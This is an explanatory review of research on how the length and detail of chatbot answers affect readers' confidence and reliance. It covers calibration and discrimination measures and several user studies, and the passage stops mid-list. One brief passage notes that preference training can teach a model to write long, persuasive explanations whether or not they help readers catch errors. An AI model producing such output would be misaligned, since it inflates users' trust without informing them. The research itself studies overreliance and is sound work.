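# Answer length and explanation detail as cues to AI confidence

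## How a reader's confidence in an AI answer is measured

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, answer questions in fluent prose, but some of their answers are wrong. Most readers have only the text to help them tell which ones. Researchers study how well readers do this by asking them how likely an answer is to be right, then comparing their estimates with whether it was. The length of the text may sway readers, even though it can vary a great deal while the answer stays the same.

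In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) applied the measures described below to answer length. In one school physics question, a moving 1.5 kg cart hits a 0.5 kg cart at rest and sticks to it, and the respondent must choose whether the two carts immediately afterwards have the same velocity, kinetic energy, mass or linear momentum. The correct option is A, velocity, and the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 justify it in several styles. One version has nine words: "I am not sure that the answer is [A]." Another takes about a hundred words to express the same doubt about the same answer. It mentions that velocity has both magnitude and direction and raises the possibility that the carts move in different directions, but then drops it, since carts that stick together move together.

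A reader who knows mechanics can check the reasoning in the longer version and will notice that the worry about direction was needless from the start. For other readers, the value of the extra words depends on whether the model writes such paragraphs just as often when its answer is wrong, which they can't see. If it does, the paragraph is no evidence for option A, and a reader who becomes more confident on seeing it has made a mistake, even though option A is right.

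### Human confidence and model confidence

Human confidence is a reader's estimate of the probability that the model's answer is correct. Experimenters measure it by showing someone the question and the model's text and asking for a number. Steyvers and colleagues did this with 40 questions per participant and did not show participants any of the model's internal figures.

Model confidence is the probability that a model assigns to its answer. A language model writes by giving a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. For a question with options A to D, researchers take the probabilities of the four letters and rescale them to add up to one. The model confidence is the rescaled probability of the chosen letter. For questions without options, researchers let the model answer, ask it whether that answer is true or false, and use the share of probability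 it gives to "true". Chat products normally don't show these numbers. In a toy example that Steyvers and colleagues use to explain their method, the correct option is A, but the model gives option C a probability of 0.46, and a reader of its explanation gives C a probability of 0.95.

A model's token probabilities and its written statements of certainty, such as "I'm 70% sure", are different measures of its confidence. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) reviews the research on both and reports that token probabilities tend to be better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

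### Calibration and discrimination

A reader is well calibrated when stated confidence agrees with actual accuracy: of all the answers to which the reader gives 70%, 70% turn out right. The usual summary of departures from this ideal is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The analyst sorts all $N$ ratings into $M$ bins of equal width (0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on), finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, with more weight for fuller bins:

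$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{conf}(B_m)-\text{acc}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $B_m$ is the set of ratings in bin $m$, and an ECE of zero means perfect calibration. Because the formula takes the absolute size of each gap, ECE does not show whether readers are overconfident or underconfident in the answers. Mean confidence minus accuracy does, and it is often easier to interpret.

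Discrimination is the ability to give correct answers higher confidence than incorrect ones, whatever the overall level of confidence. Psychologists also call it metacognitive sensitivity. Its common measure is AUC, short for "area under the curve", which equals the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer got a higher rating than a randomly chosen incorrect one:

$$\text{AUC}=\frac{1}{N_{\text{correct}}\,N_{\text{wrong}}}\sum_{i}\sum_{j} I(C_i>C_j)$$

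The sum covers every pair of a correct answer $i$ and a wrong answer $j$. $C_i$ and $C_j$ are their confidence ratings, and $I$ is 1 when the correct answer has the higher rating and 0 otherwise. A value of 1 means that every correct answer is rated above every wrong one, and 0.5 is the value expected from random ratings. As written, the formula gives no credit for ties, so a reader who rates every answer 0.8 would score 0. The usual convention counts a tie as half, which gives that reader 0.5, the appropriate score for ratings that don't distinguish between answers.

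Confidence ratings can have perfect discrimination and poor calibration, or good calibration and no discrimination. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) describes someone who gives every correct response 100% and every incorrect one 99%. These ratings separate correct from incorrect responses perfectly, but their calibration is terrible. A reader who gives every answer 50% when half of the answers are right is perfectly calibrated, but the ratings are useless for deciding which answers to believe.

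If a reader gives confidence ratings of 0.8 and 0.6 to two correct answers, and 0.7 and 0.5 to two wrong ones, there are four ways to pair a correct answer with a wrong one. The correct answer has the higher rating in three of those pairs (0.8 against 0.7, 0.8 against 0.5, and 0.6 against 0.5), so AUC is 0.75. Mean confidence is 0.65 and accuracy is 0.50, so confidence exceeds accuracy by 0.15.

Now suppose that the model explains all four answers at greater length and the reader adds 0.15 to every rating. The correct answers are now rated 0.95 and 0.75, and the wrong ones 0.85 and 0.65. Their order has not changed, so AUC is still 0.75, but the excess of confidence over accuracy has doubled to 0.30. The reader is more confident but no better at telling correct answers from wrong ones. Whether longer answers have this effect on people, and why, is the central question in research on length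 as a cue.

Four ratings are too few for a reliable ECE because the result depends on how they are binned. If all four share one bin, ECE rises from 0.15 to 0.30, as the excess does, but if each has its own bin, ECE stays at 0.45. Real studies have more data, but not always enough. Steyvers and colleagues could compute AUC for each participant but had to pool participants to compute ECE.

An older measure, the Brier score, combines both qualities in one figure. It is the average squared difference between the rating and the outcome, with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. In *How to measure metacognition*, Fleming and Lau (2014) describe how to split the score into three parts, which reflect calibration, discrimination and how often the answers were right. In the example, the score worsens from 0.235 to about 0.30 with no loss of discrimination. A reader who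 rated every answer 0.5 would score 0.25, so the ratings went from slightly better than that baseline to worse than it.

There is also a practical reason to measure calibration and discrimination separately. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) points out that developers can often fix the calibration of an AI system's reported confidence afterwards by rescaling the numbers, whereas better discrimination typically requires changing the system or its training. Much the same should hold for readers. If every reader's confidence were 0.15 too high, telling them so might lower it. But a uniform correction can't fix the order when a reader is more confident in a wrong answer than in a right one.

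### Accepting or rejecting an answer

Outside the laboratory, people rarely state their confidence as a probability; they just decide whether to use the answer. Reliance means acting on the model's answer, and researchers usually measure it as adopting the answer or agreeing with it. Overreliance is adopting or agreeing with a wrong answer, and underreliance is rejecting a correct one.

For decisions of this yes-or-no kind, researchers borrow from signal detection theory, which describes how well an observer tells a signal from noise. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, treat correct AI advice as the signal. Accepting correct advice is a hit and accepting wrong advice is a false alarm. They count only cases in which the person and the AI disagreed at first, since someone who already agreed had nothing to accept. From the hit rate (HR) and the false alarm rate (FAR)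 come two numbers:

$$d'=z(\text{HR})-z(\text{FAR})\qquad\qquad c=-\tfrac{1}{2}\,\bigl[z(\text{HR})+z(\text{FAR})\bigr]$$

The function $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The sensitivity $d'$ measures how well a person tells right advice from wrong, and is zero for someone who accepts both equally often. The response criterion $c$ measures a person's overall tendency to accept or reject advice, regardless of its quality. It is positive for someone who tends to reject advice and negative for someone who tends to accept it.

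Berger and colleagues used ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, on subjects ranging from skin lesions to fake hotel reviews. The AI systems were mostly classifiers rather than chatbots. People who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer in 34% of the cases where it was right and 20% of the cases where it was wrong. Applying the formulas to these averages gives a $d'$ of about 0.43 and a criterion of about 0.63, which correspond to little ability to tell good advice from bad and a strong tendency to keep one's own view.

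Suppose the same people became much more compliant and accepted 80% of the right advice and 66% of the wrong advice. Their $d'$ would still be 0.43, and only the criterion would change, from 0.63 to −0.63. But their final decisions in the disputed cases would improve, from about 52% right to about 62%, because the AI was right in more of those cases than the humans were. A rise in decision accuracy is therefore weak evidence that people have learned to judge the advice, since they may just be deferring more often to a system that is usually right.

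The meaning of an error rate also depends on what it is a percentage of. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) report both the share of wrong answers that readers accept and "false trust", the share of accepted answers that are wrong. A reader who accepts everything has a false trust of 50% with a model that is wrong half the time and 10% with a model that is wrong one time in ten, even though the reader behaves the same way. The share of wrong answers accepted is 100% in both cases, so it is the better measure of overreliance when models differ in accuracy.

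Fleming and Lau advise against computing $d'$ from confidence ratings by counting high ratings as acceptances. The formula assumes that the internal signals behind correct and incorrect cases follow normal curves of equal spread. That assumption fails for confidence in one's own judgments, so a general shift in confidence can change $d'$. AUC doesn't require this assumption. Fleming and Lau add that people distinguish correct from incorrect cases better on easy tasks than on hard ones. A fair comparison of two answer styles therefore uses the same questions for both, as Steyvers and colleagues did by rotating the styles across questions.

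### Why average trust cannot show that an explanation helped

Many studies ask participants only how much they trust a system. Fleming and Lau describe a problem with such overall ratings in their own field, where people rate their own memory or skill. A single rating cannot separate a general tendency toward high or low confidence from an ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The four answers from earlier show the same problem for trust in a model. Each row below shows one way an explanation might raise mean confidence from 0.65 to 0.75.

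| Effect of the explanation | Ratings of the correct answers | Ratings of the wrong answers | Mean confidence | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 0.10 to every rating | 0.90, 0.70 | 0.80, 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Adds 0.20 to correct answers only | 1.00, 0.80 | 0.70, 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Adds 0.20 to wrong answers only | 0.80, 0.60 | 0.90, 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

An experimenter who recorded only average trust would report the same success for all three rows, even though readers in one row come to judge every answer correctly and readers in another would be more accurate if they reversed their judgments.

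Ratings of helpfulness are also a poor measure of how much an explanation helps people judge an answer. Palod and colleagues gave high-school graduates hard science and mathematics problems with AI answers, half of them wrong, and paid a bonus for each correct verdict on an answer. Some participants saw a post-hoc explanation, which a model writes after the answer is fixed to justify it. Others saw the reasoning trace, the intermediate text that a reasoning model produces before it answers. Participants rated the post-hoc explanations helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer in 83% of responses, and the traces in 56.5%. Their verdicts were right about equally often, 58.3% of the time with post-hoc explanations and 60.4% with traces. When participants called a trace helpful, they accepted the answer 86.7% of the time and judged 55.8% of answers correctly. When they called it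 unhelpful, they accepted the answer 35.6% of the time and judged 66.7% correctly. Participants chose which traces to call helpful, so these last figures do not prove that a helpful-looking trace causes bad judgment.

Agreement has a different weakness as a measure, because high agreement can be sensible rather than blind. In the multiple-choice experiments of Steyvers and colleagues, participants gave the same answer as the model in 82% of responses. Most of them had no expertise in the subjects, and deferring to the model was the better choice. When they gave a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

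In the same experiments, the researchers selected responses in which the wording of the explanation ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure", "I am sure") matched the model's confidence. With these responses, human confidence was better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones, but participants' own answers were no more accurate. A reader who rightly suspects that option C is wrong still has to choose among A, B and D, and these readers did not know enough to do so. Palod and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which Zhang, Liao and Bellamy found that displaying an AI system's confidence scores brought trust closer to accuracy without improving decisions. A justified suspicion is more useful outside a multiple-choice test, where the reader can look the matter up or ask someone who knows.

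People also judge answers by comparing them. In preference training, people (or models standing in for them) choose the answer they prefer from several responses to the same request. Developers then train the model to produce answers like the chosen ones, often using a reward model, a separate model that learns from these choices to score new answers. Each choice records a preference but no estimate of whether the answer is true, so if people prefer long explanations, the model can learn to write them whether or not they help anyone spot an error.

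## Experiments that lengthen the answer

To test whether people believe longer answers more, an experimenter has to keep the answer fixed and change the amount of text around it. Steyvers and colleagues (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, January 2025) did this with the cart question and several hundred others. They recruited 301 native English speakers in the United States through Prolific, an online platform for paid studies. Of these, 122 read the models' default explanations, and the other 179 read versions in which the researchers had varied both the length and the stated confidence.

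### Nine versions of the same answer

GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered the multiple-choice questions, which came from MMLU, a standard test for language models that runs from high-school to professional level. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini answered the short-answer questions, which came from the quiz collection TriviaQA. All three models date from 2022 to 2024.

The researchers chose questions on which the model's confidence ranged fairly evenly from low to high. This gave them plenty of wrong answers but made the models look less accurate than they usually are. GPT-4o mini was right on 63% of the chosen trivia questions, compared with 85% of a larger sample of 5,000. If readers expected the model to be as accurate as usual, some of their overconfidence came from the selection of questions. This doesn't affect the comparison between lengths, because the same questions appeared at every length.

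The researchers told the model which answer it had given and asked it to explain why it was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure" of it. They set no limit on length for the long explanations and told the model to use as few words as possible for the short ones. The third length kept only the statement of confidence, such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]." Three wordings at three lengths gave nine versions of each answer. Because the long explanations had no length limit, the experiment strictly speaking tested what happens when answers get shorter. The table gives the median lengths, along with AUC figures for the models and their readers.

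| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of question | Multiple choice | Multiple choice | Short answer |
| Model's accuracy on the chosen questions | 55% | 50% | 63% |
| Words in a long explanation (median) | 115 | 64 | 95 |
| Words in a short explanation (median) | 34 | 24 | 24 |
| Words in a bare statement (median) | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| AUC of model confidence | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
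| AUC of readers, default explanations | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| AUC of readers, wording matched to model confidence | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

### More confidence without better discrimination

Steyvers and colleagues report their comparisons as Bayes factors. A Bayes factor of 25 means the data are 25 times as likely if two versions produce different levels of confidence than if they don't. A value below 1 favours no difference, and the researchers count anything above 10 as strong evidence.

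Readers had more confidence in answers with a short explanation than in bare statements (Bayes factor above 100), and more in answers with a long explanation than a short one (Bayes factor of 25). Longer explanations raised confidence overall even though some of the extra text in the "not sure" versions expressed further doubts, which should have lowered it if anything.

The bare statement gives no reason, so going from 9 words to 24 or 34 adds an explanation. Only the step from the short explanation to the long one lengthens an existing explanation. The evidence for that step is strong by the usual standards but weaker than the evidence for adding an explanation. The longer explanations also contained more reasons, so the comparison can't separate the effect of length from the effect of content.

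The answer was the same in all nine versions, so the model was no more accurate when its explanation was longer. On the multiple-choice questions, readers of the default explanations already overestimated the models' accuracy, and any further confidence would make their estimates worse.

The extra text did not help readers tell right answers from wrong ones either. Their average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare statements, compared with 0.5 for random ratings. The Bayes factor for this difference was 0.23, so the data are about four times as likely if length has no effect on discrimination as if it has one. The researchers classify this as moderate evidence for no effect.

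Both figures are lower than the 0.59 or 0.60 that readers achieved with default explanations, probably because the researchers assigned the wording without regard to whether the answer was right. About a third of the right answers came with "I am not sure" and about a third of the wrong ones with "I am sure", so readers who took these statements seriously would sometimes have trusted a wrong answer over a right one. That noise could hide a modest benefit from longer explanations. Each participant also rated only about 13 answers at each length, which makes the individual AUC values imprecise, although averaging over 179 people removes much of the error.

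But random wording can't explain the results with default explanations, which were the models' natural length. Readers of these explanations still had a far lower AUC than the models' own token probabilities, which had an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78. Readers who thought they knew the subject did not do much better than those who didn't. With GPT-3.5, people who rated their expertise on a topic above 50% had an AUC of 0.60 and the rest had 0.58, a gap the researchers could not distinguish from chance.

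### Length compared with stated confidence

The wording had a larger effect than the length. Readers gave higher ratings after "I am somewhat sure" than after "I am not sure", and the highest after "I am sure". Steyvers and colleagues report Bayes factors above 100 for both increases across the three models.

The size of an effect can be roughly estimated from the number of participants and the Bayes factor, which measures the strength of the evidence. If the researchers compared two average ratings for each participant using the usual default settings, a Bayes factor of 25 with 179 participants corresponds to an average difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation, where the standard deviation describes how much the difference varies from person to person. With 60 participants, as in a single experiment, a Bayes factor of 100 requires a difference of about half a standard deviation.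 If each of the three experiments passed 100 on its own, each step in wording had at least about twice the effect of going from a short explanation to a long one. These estimates can't be converted into percentage points of confidence without knowing how much the differences varied between participants.

The benefit of matching the wording to the model's confidence, mentioned earlier, comes from a simulation. Steyvers and colleagues used two confidence thresholds to assign a wording to each answer: "I am not sure" up to the lower threshold, "I am sure" above the upper one, and "I am somewhat sure" in between. They then analysed only the ratings from participants who had happened to see that answer with the assigned wording. For GPT-3.5 the thresholds were 0.65 and 0.75, so for an answer with a model confidence of 0.70 they kept only the ratings of the "somewhat sure" versions.

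With the matched wording, readers' AUC rose to between 0.65 and 0.69 (last row of the table). For GPT-3.5, the expected calibration error fell from 0.26 to 0.15. The researchers chose the thresholds that worked best on the same data, which probably makes the rule look better than it would on new data. But the exact choice mattered little, since the average AUC over all the thresholds they tried for GPT-3.5 was still 0.65. In a further experiment with 81 people, the models rewrote their default explanations to sound more or less sure, and the improvements were similar.

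The rule did not use length. A short phrase about certainty helped readers when it depended on the model's confidence, whereas dozens of extra words of explanation had not helped them. No participant in these experiments used a system that chose its wording this way, and people might respond differently if they learned over time that the phrases were informative.

### A possible advantage for medium-length answers

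Confidence ratings don't directly measure how many mistakes readers would catch. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 24 professionals from fields such as finance, healthcare and technology to judge 15 answers from ChatGPT, running GPT-5. The questions came from a modified version of the Watson–Glaser test, a critical-thinking test that employers give to job applicants. One question is whether calling freedom of speech an important right in modern society assumes that it hasn't always been an important part of democracy.

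Each answer gave a step-by-step analysis and a yes-or-no conclusion in 42 to 150 words. Eight answers were correct, and the researchers had planted errors in the other seven. Participants had to say whether the answer was correct. The table shows the estimated probability that they judged it correctly, with 95% intervals.

| Length of the answer | When the answer was wrong | When the answer was correct |
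|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.25 (0.13 to 0.42) | 0.72 (0.53 to 0.85) |
| Medium | 0.54 (0.36 to 0.71) | 0.81 (0.72 to 0.88) |
| Long | 0.31 (0.17 to 0.49) | 0.80 (0.54 to 0.93) |

Participants misjudged wrong answers as correct about 75% of the time for short answers, 46% for medium ones and 69% for long ones. Combined with the figures for correct answers, these rates give a sensitivity ($d'$) of about −0.1 for short answers, 1.0 for medium and 0.3 for long. Participants could not tell right from wrong among the short answers, and did much better with the medium ones.

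People accepted long wrong answers slightly less than short ones, which is not what one would expect if they simply trusted longer answers more. Friedman and colleagues had predicted that medium-length answers would do best, based on a note-taking study in which moderate help from AI led to better test results than heavy help. They recommend that developers limit answer length unless the user asks for more detail.

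Friedman and colleagues' evidence is too weak to support that advice. They had seven wrong answers across three length groups, or two or three per group on average, and each question had an answer of only one length. The good result for medium answers could come from two or three mistakes that happened to be easy to spot. They argue that their statistical model avoids this problem by giving every question its own baseline, but a baseline can't separate a question's difficulty from its answer's length when nobody saw that question with an answer of another length.

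The model also appears to have no such baseline for participants, even though each made 15 judgments and some people are more inclined to accept an answer than others. The intervals may therefore be too narrow, although they are already wide enough that the one for medium-length wrong answers overlaps with those for both short and long ones. The researchers split ChatGPT's answers into thirds by word count instead of setting the lengths in advance, so the boundaries between "short", "medium" and "long" depend on this particular set of 15 answers.

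The kind of error also matters. Friedman and colleagues left the reasoning intact and changed only the conclusion. One participant noticed that "the breakdown seems fine but then there is a switch at the end". Readers can catch such an error by seeing that the conclusion contradicts the argument, and a longer argument gives them more chances to see it. When a model makes its own mistake, its explanation will often support it. More text might then make the error harder to catch, but this experiment can't show whether it does.

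### Longer explanations and changes of mind

Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026), in *The Explanation Makes Sense*, tested whether a longer explanation makes people more likely to change their minds. They asked 124 people in the United States to each classify three short news excerpts as left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning. Participants then saw GPT-4o's classification with an explanation and could revise their own. Half of them got a one-sentence explanation of about 25 words, and the other half got three bullet points totaling about 54 words.

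People who read the detailed explanations changed 37 of their 186 classifications, and those who read the brief ones changed 14 of 186. When their initial classification differed from GPT-4o's, participants switched to its label in 32 of 76 cases with detailed explanations and in 10 of 68 with brief ones.

Confidence did not follow the same pattern. It rose by 0.49 points on a seven-point scale with detailed explanations and 0.38 with brief ones, and Wang and colleagues found no effect of detail after adjusting for other differences. Participants rated confidence in their own classification rather than in the AI's answer, so this result conflicts less with those of Steyvers and colleagues than it might seem. Someone who switches labels can be just as sure of the new label as they were of the old one, even if their confidence in the AI's answer has risen a great deal.

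The additional changes of mind did not bring people closer to the reference labels, which came from the political leaning that the website AllSides assigns to each publisher. Of the 37 changes with detailed explanations, 14 moved to the reference label and 14 moved away from it. With brief explanations, there were five of each. The remaining changes were between two labels that both differed from the reference. Readers of the detailed explanations were more responsive to GPT-4o but apparently no more selective about when to follow it. These counts are weak evidence about accuracy because a publisher's general leaning may not describe a particular excerpt, and reasonable people can disagree about where an excerpt belongs.

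The comparison also has some problems. Wang and colleagues generated the brief and detailed explanations separately, and GPT-4o gave a different label the second time for 8 of the 60 articles. Excluding those articles made little difference to the result. The group with detailed explanations was also less confident initially, and unsure people may be easier to sway. After the researchers adjusted for initial confidence, the odds of changing a classification were still about three times as high with detailed explanations. That estimate is uncertain because there were only 51 changes in total, and its 95% interval is about 1.5 to 7.

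### Whether the effect levels off

The explanations in these experiments are shorter than many chatbot answers, which can run to several hundred words. Maehigashi and Yamada (2025) tested a wider range of lengths in *Effects of AI Explanation Length on User Trust and Acceptance*. Participants chose a route with the help of an AI recommendation, which came with an explanation of 50, 100, 300 or 1,000 Japanese characters. Maehigashi and Yamada estimate that 100 characters correspond to about 50 English words, so the longest explanation was equivalent to about 500.

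People accepted the AI's recommendation more often when its explanation had 300 or 1,000 characters than when it had 50. Acceptance did not differ between 100, 300 and 1,000 characters, and length did not affect people's ratings of their trust in the AI. Maehigashi and Yamada conclude that explanations have a threshold, around 100 characters in their study, beyond which more text does not change whether people accept the advice.

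A threshold of about 50 English words would fit the other results quite well, because it falls between the short and long texts in both studies. Steyvers and colleagues compared explanations of 24 to 34 words with explanations of 64 to 115, and Wang and colleagues compared about 25 words with about 54. If the same holds for factual questions, lengthening an answer from 150 words to 500 may add little confidence.

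Choosing a route is partly a matter of preference, so Maehigashi and Yamada's experiment could not test whether people accept more wrong answers. They published only an abstract, which gives no sample sizes, so we can't tell whether the longer explanations had no further effect or the experiment was too small to detect one.

In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), a study of how personalised and warm chatbot answers influence people, the length of the answers a participant received also did not predict how much that person's confidence changed. But the researchers did not vary length on its own. Personalising the answers made them 21 words longer on average, and the researchers point out that their analysis can't separate the effect of length from that of personalisation. A difference of 21 words is also small next to the differences that Steyvers and colleagues created.

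### The state of replication

None of these four later studies replicates the main finding of Steyvers and colleagues, that longer explanations raise readers' confidence in an answer without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. A replication would need to show readers the same right and wrong answers at several lengths and ask how likely each one is to be correct. Wang and colleagues provide indirect support, because their participants followed the AI more often when it gave longer explanations. Friedman and colleagues found a different pattern, but they had too few wrong answers for it to count as a failed replication.

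In the original study, the Bayes factors for length come from the three models' combined data, so they don't establish that the effect holds for each model separately. A replication with a single model could show whether it holds for that model. Steyvers and colleagues also leave open whether their results extend to longer, open-ended questions. An experimenter could test this by taking mistakes that a current model made on its own, such as in answers to medical or programming questions, and presenting them alongside correct answers at 50, 150 and 500 words.

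## Experiments that add an explanation or show the model's reasoning

In most experiments, people accept more right answers and more wrong ones when the answers come with explanations. Readers in Steyvers and colleagues' study also became more confident in answers that had explanations. That could be reasonable, because an explanation gives readers something to check, and a wrong answer should be harder to justify than a right one. But readers who use explanations this way should accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones.

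### An early result with classifiers

Before chatbots were common, researchers studied explanations with classifiers, AI systems that sort things into categories. People often made better decisions when a classifier explained its advice. But Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) reviewed these studies in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* and noticed that the AI alone would nearly always have done better than people with its help, so people could have improved just by deferring to it more. In one study on spotting fake hotel reviews, people got 51% right on their own and 75% with the AI's help, while the AI alone got 87%.

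Bansal and colleagues therefore chose test items on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Their 1,626 participants judged whether beer and book reviews were positive or negative, or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The explanations for reviews highlighted the words that had influenced the AI's classification, while those for LSAT questions were written arguments for the answer the AI recommended.

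People working with the AI did better than people alone or the AI alone. But explanations did not significantly improve on showing only the AI's confidence. They often made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects nearly cancelled out.

A pilot study with beer reviews suggests one way this happens. When a review opens with praise but ends with criticism, and the AI highlights only the praise, a reader may stop there and miss the criticism. Highlighting words supporting each classification reduced the harm when the AI was wrong, but overall accuracy was lower than with one-sided highlighting. The researchers then tried explaining the alternative only when the AI had low confidence, but this did not significantly improve decisions either.

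### Explanations written by a language model

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested the kind of explanations that chatbots write. They gave 308 adults in the United States eight factual questions each, with two possible answers per question, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Each question came with an answer from a fictitious AI system called Theta. Theta's answers were either right or wrong, with or without an explanation, and with or without links to three sources. Each participant saw one answer for each of the eight combinations. Participants did not learn how accurate Theta was or whether their own answers were right.

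OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the explanations. The researchers asked it to explain why the right answer was correct and, separately, why the wrong answer was correct, with a limit of 180 words. For the version without an explanation, they kept only the sentence that states the answer.

| | Answer only | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with Theta when it was right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
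| Agreed with Theta when it was wrong | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| Confidence in own final answer, Theta right (1–7) | 4.55 | 5.26 | 5.50 | 5.83 |
| Confidence in own final answer, Theta wrong (1–7) | 4.92 | 5.47 | 5.43 | 5.61 |
| Rating of Theta's justification, Theta right (1–7) | 2.58 | 5.52 | 4.45 | 5.99 |
| Rating of Theta's justification, Theta wrong (1–7) | 2.81 | 5.51 | 3.90 | 5.44 |

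Without sources, an explanation raised agreement with right answers by 11 percentage points and agreement with wrong ones by about 5. Participants' own accuracy therefore rose from 67.2% to 78.2% when Theta was right and fell from 21.8% to 17.2% when it was wrong. With about 300 responses in each cell, the difference between the two increases in agreement could easily be due to chance. Kim and colleagues note that Si and colleagues had already found more reliance on wrong answers in a smaller fact-checking study with 16 participants per condition.

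Participants thought the explanations justified wrong answers about as well as right ones (5.51 and 5.52 out of 7). When Theta was wrong, they wrote a follow-up question 28% of the time if it gave an explanation and 65% of the time if it didn't.

Even without an explanation, people agreed more often with wrong answers than with right ones because of the questions Kim and colleagues chose. They wanted questions that people could not answer from memory, so they kept the 12 that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got right. On questions like these, the wrong answer tends to sound more plausible. The low accuracy in this experiment therefore doesn't show how well people do on ordinary questions.

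The averages in the table give a signal detection sensitivity ($d'$) of about −0.3 for bare answers and −0.2 with explanations, so participants remained unable to tell right answers from wrong ones. Explanations moved the criterion from about −0.6 to −0.9, which means participants became more willing to agree with whatever Theta answered. Sources alone hardly changed the criterion but raised sensitivity to about 0.15, which is still very low.

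Explanations can still improve decisions overall. If Theta were right 90% of the time and people treated its right and wrong answers as they did in the experiment, explanations would raise their accuracy from about 63% to 72%, because people would reject far fewer right answers. By the same calculation, explanations improve accuracy whenever the model is right more than about 30% of the time. But people would also accept slightly more of the wrong answers, which matters most where a single mistake has serious consequences.

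Kim and colleagues also watched 16 people use ChatGPT freely to answer questions of this kind. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 of 48 tasks, and participants ended up agreeing with it in nine of those. The researchers then had them repeat the tasks and encouraged them to ask follow-up questions, such as asking for a step-by-step explanation or sources. Participants gave the same final answer in 44 of 47 tasks, but their confidence rose in 19 and fell in eight. Some said they were more confident because they had received more information. The study was small, and without a comparison group, some of the increase could have come from doing the same task twice.

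### Sources, contradictions and the cost of checking

Sources reduced agreement with wrong answers by 10 percentage points when there was no explanation. The links in this experiment led to real and mostly accurate pages, which is not always true of links from a chatbot. Participants opened a source in only 26% of the cases where they could, and 189 of the 308 never opened one. When Theta was wrong, participants who opened a source were right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but did not open them. Participants chose whether to click, so part of this difference may reflect who they were or how doubtful they already felt.

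Adding an explanation to the sources brought agreement with wrong answers back up from 68.2% to 76.9%, undoing most of the sources' benefit. This may be because a satisfying explanation makes people less inclined to look further. People clicked a little less often when there was an explanation, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. The one about Brazil began with the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live there, but then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is just under half. Participants still agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent. GPT-4o produced these contradictions by accident, and they occurred in only three questions, so the lower agreement may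 have something to do with those particular questions.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) offer an account that fits these results in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit of getting it right. Someone who receives AI advice can accept it without effort, ignore it and do the task alone, or use the explanation to check it. An explanation will reduce overreliance only if it makes checking much easier than doing the task, which it didn't in many earlier experiments. For instance, checking an explanation of a reading-comprehension answer requires reading the passage, which is most of the work of answering the question.

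They tested this account in five experiments with 731 people, who had to find the exit of a maze with the help of a simulated AI. When the maze was easy, people relied on wrong predictions equally often with and without explanations, as in earlier studies. When it was hard, those who received explanations relied on wrong predictions less. Overreliance also fell when the explanations were easier to understand and when a correct answer earned more money. In the last experiment, people placed a higher monetary value on explanations when the explanations were easy to understand or the task was hard.

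These results show that overreliance isn't inevitable, but mazes are unusually easy to check. Someone given a route can follow it and see whether it runs into a wall. An explanation of a factual answer can be clear and consistent and still contain a false figure, which readers won't discover unless they know the subject or look it up. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, the two features associated with less overreliance both made checking easier. A link saves the reader a search, and readers can find the contradiction about Brazil by doing a rough division.

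It is less clear how much incentives can help. Kim and colleagues paid all participants the same amount, so participants had little to gain from checking carefully. But Palod and colleagues paid for correct verdicts, and their participants still made many mistakes. Payment doesn't help readers who lack the knowledge to check an explanation. If Vasconcelos and colleagues are right about effort, length could also matter because a longer explanation takes more work to check, whether or not it looks more impressive.

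### Errors planted in a chain of reasoning

Nine of the 16 people in Kim and colleagues' study believed ChatGPT's explanations were more or less faithful accounts of how it had reached its answers. Some chatbots now also display step-by-step reasoning, which encourages this belief even more. People could use these steps to find where the model went wrong, but they might not notice the faulty step.

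Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, tested whether people notice. They recruited 800 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person saw one image with a short description of a social situation, a chain of reasoning about it and a verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. OpenAI's GPT-4V wrote the original chains on request, so they are closer to explanations than to reasoning traces. After confirming that the chains were free of errors, the researchers altered most of them in one of three ways:

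- They removed a sentence on which the verdict depended and smoothed over the gap.
- They rewrote a sentence so that it contradicted an earlier one.
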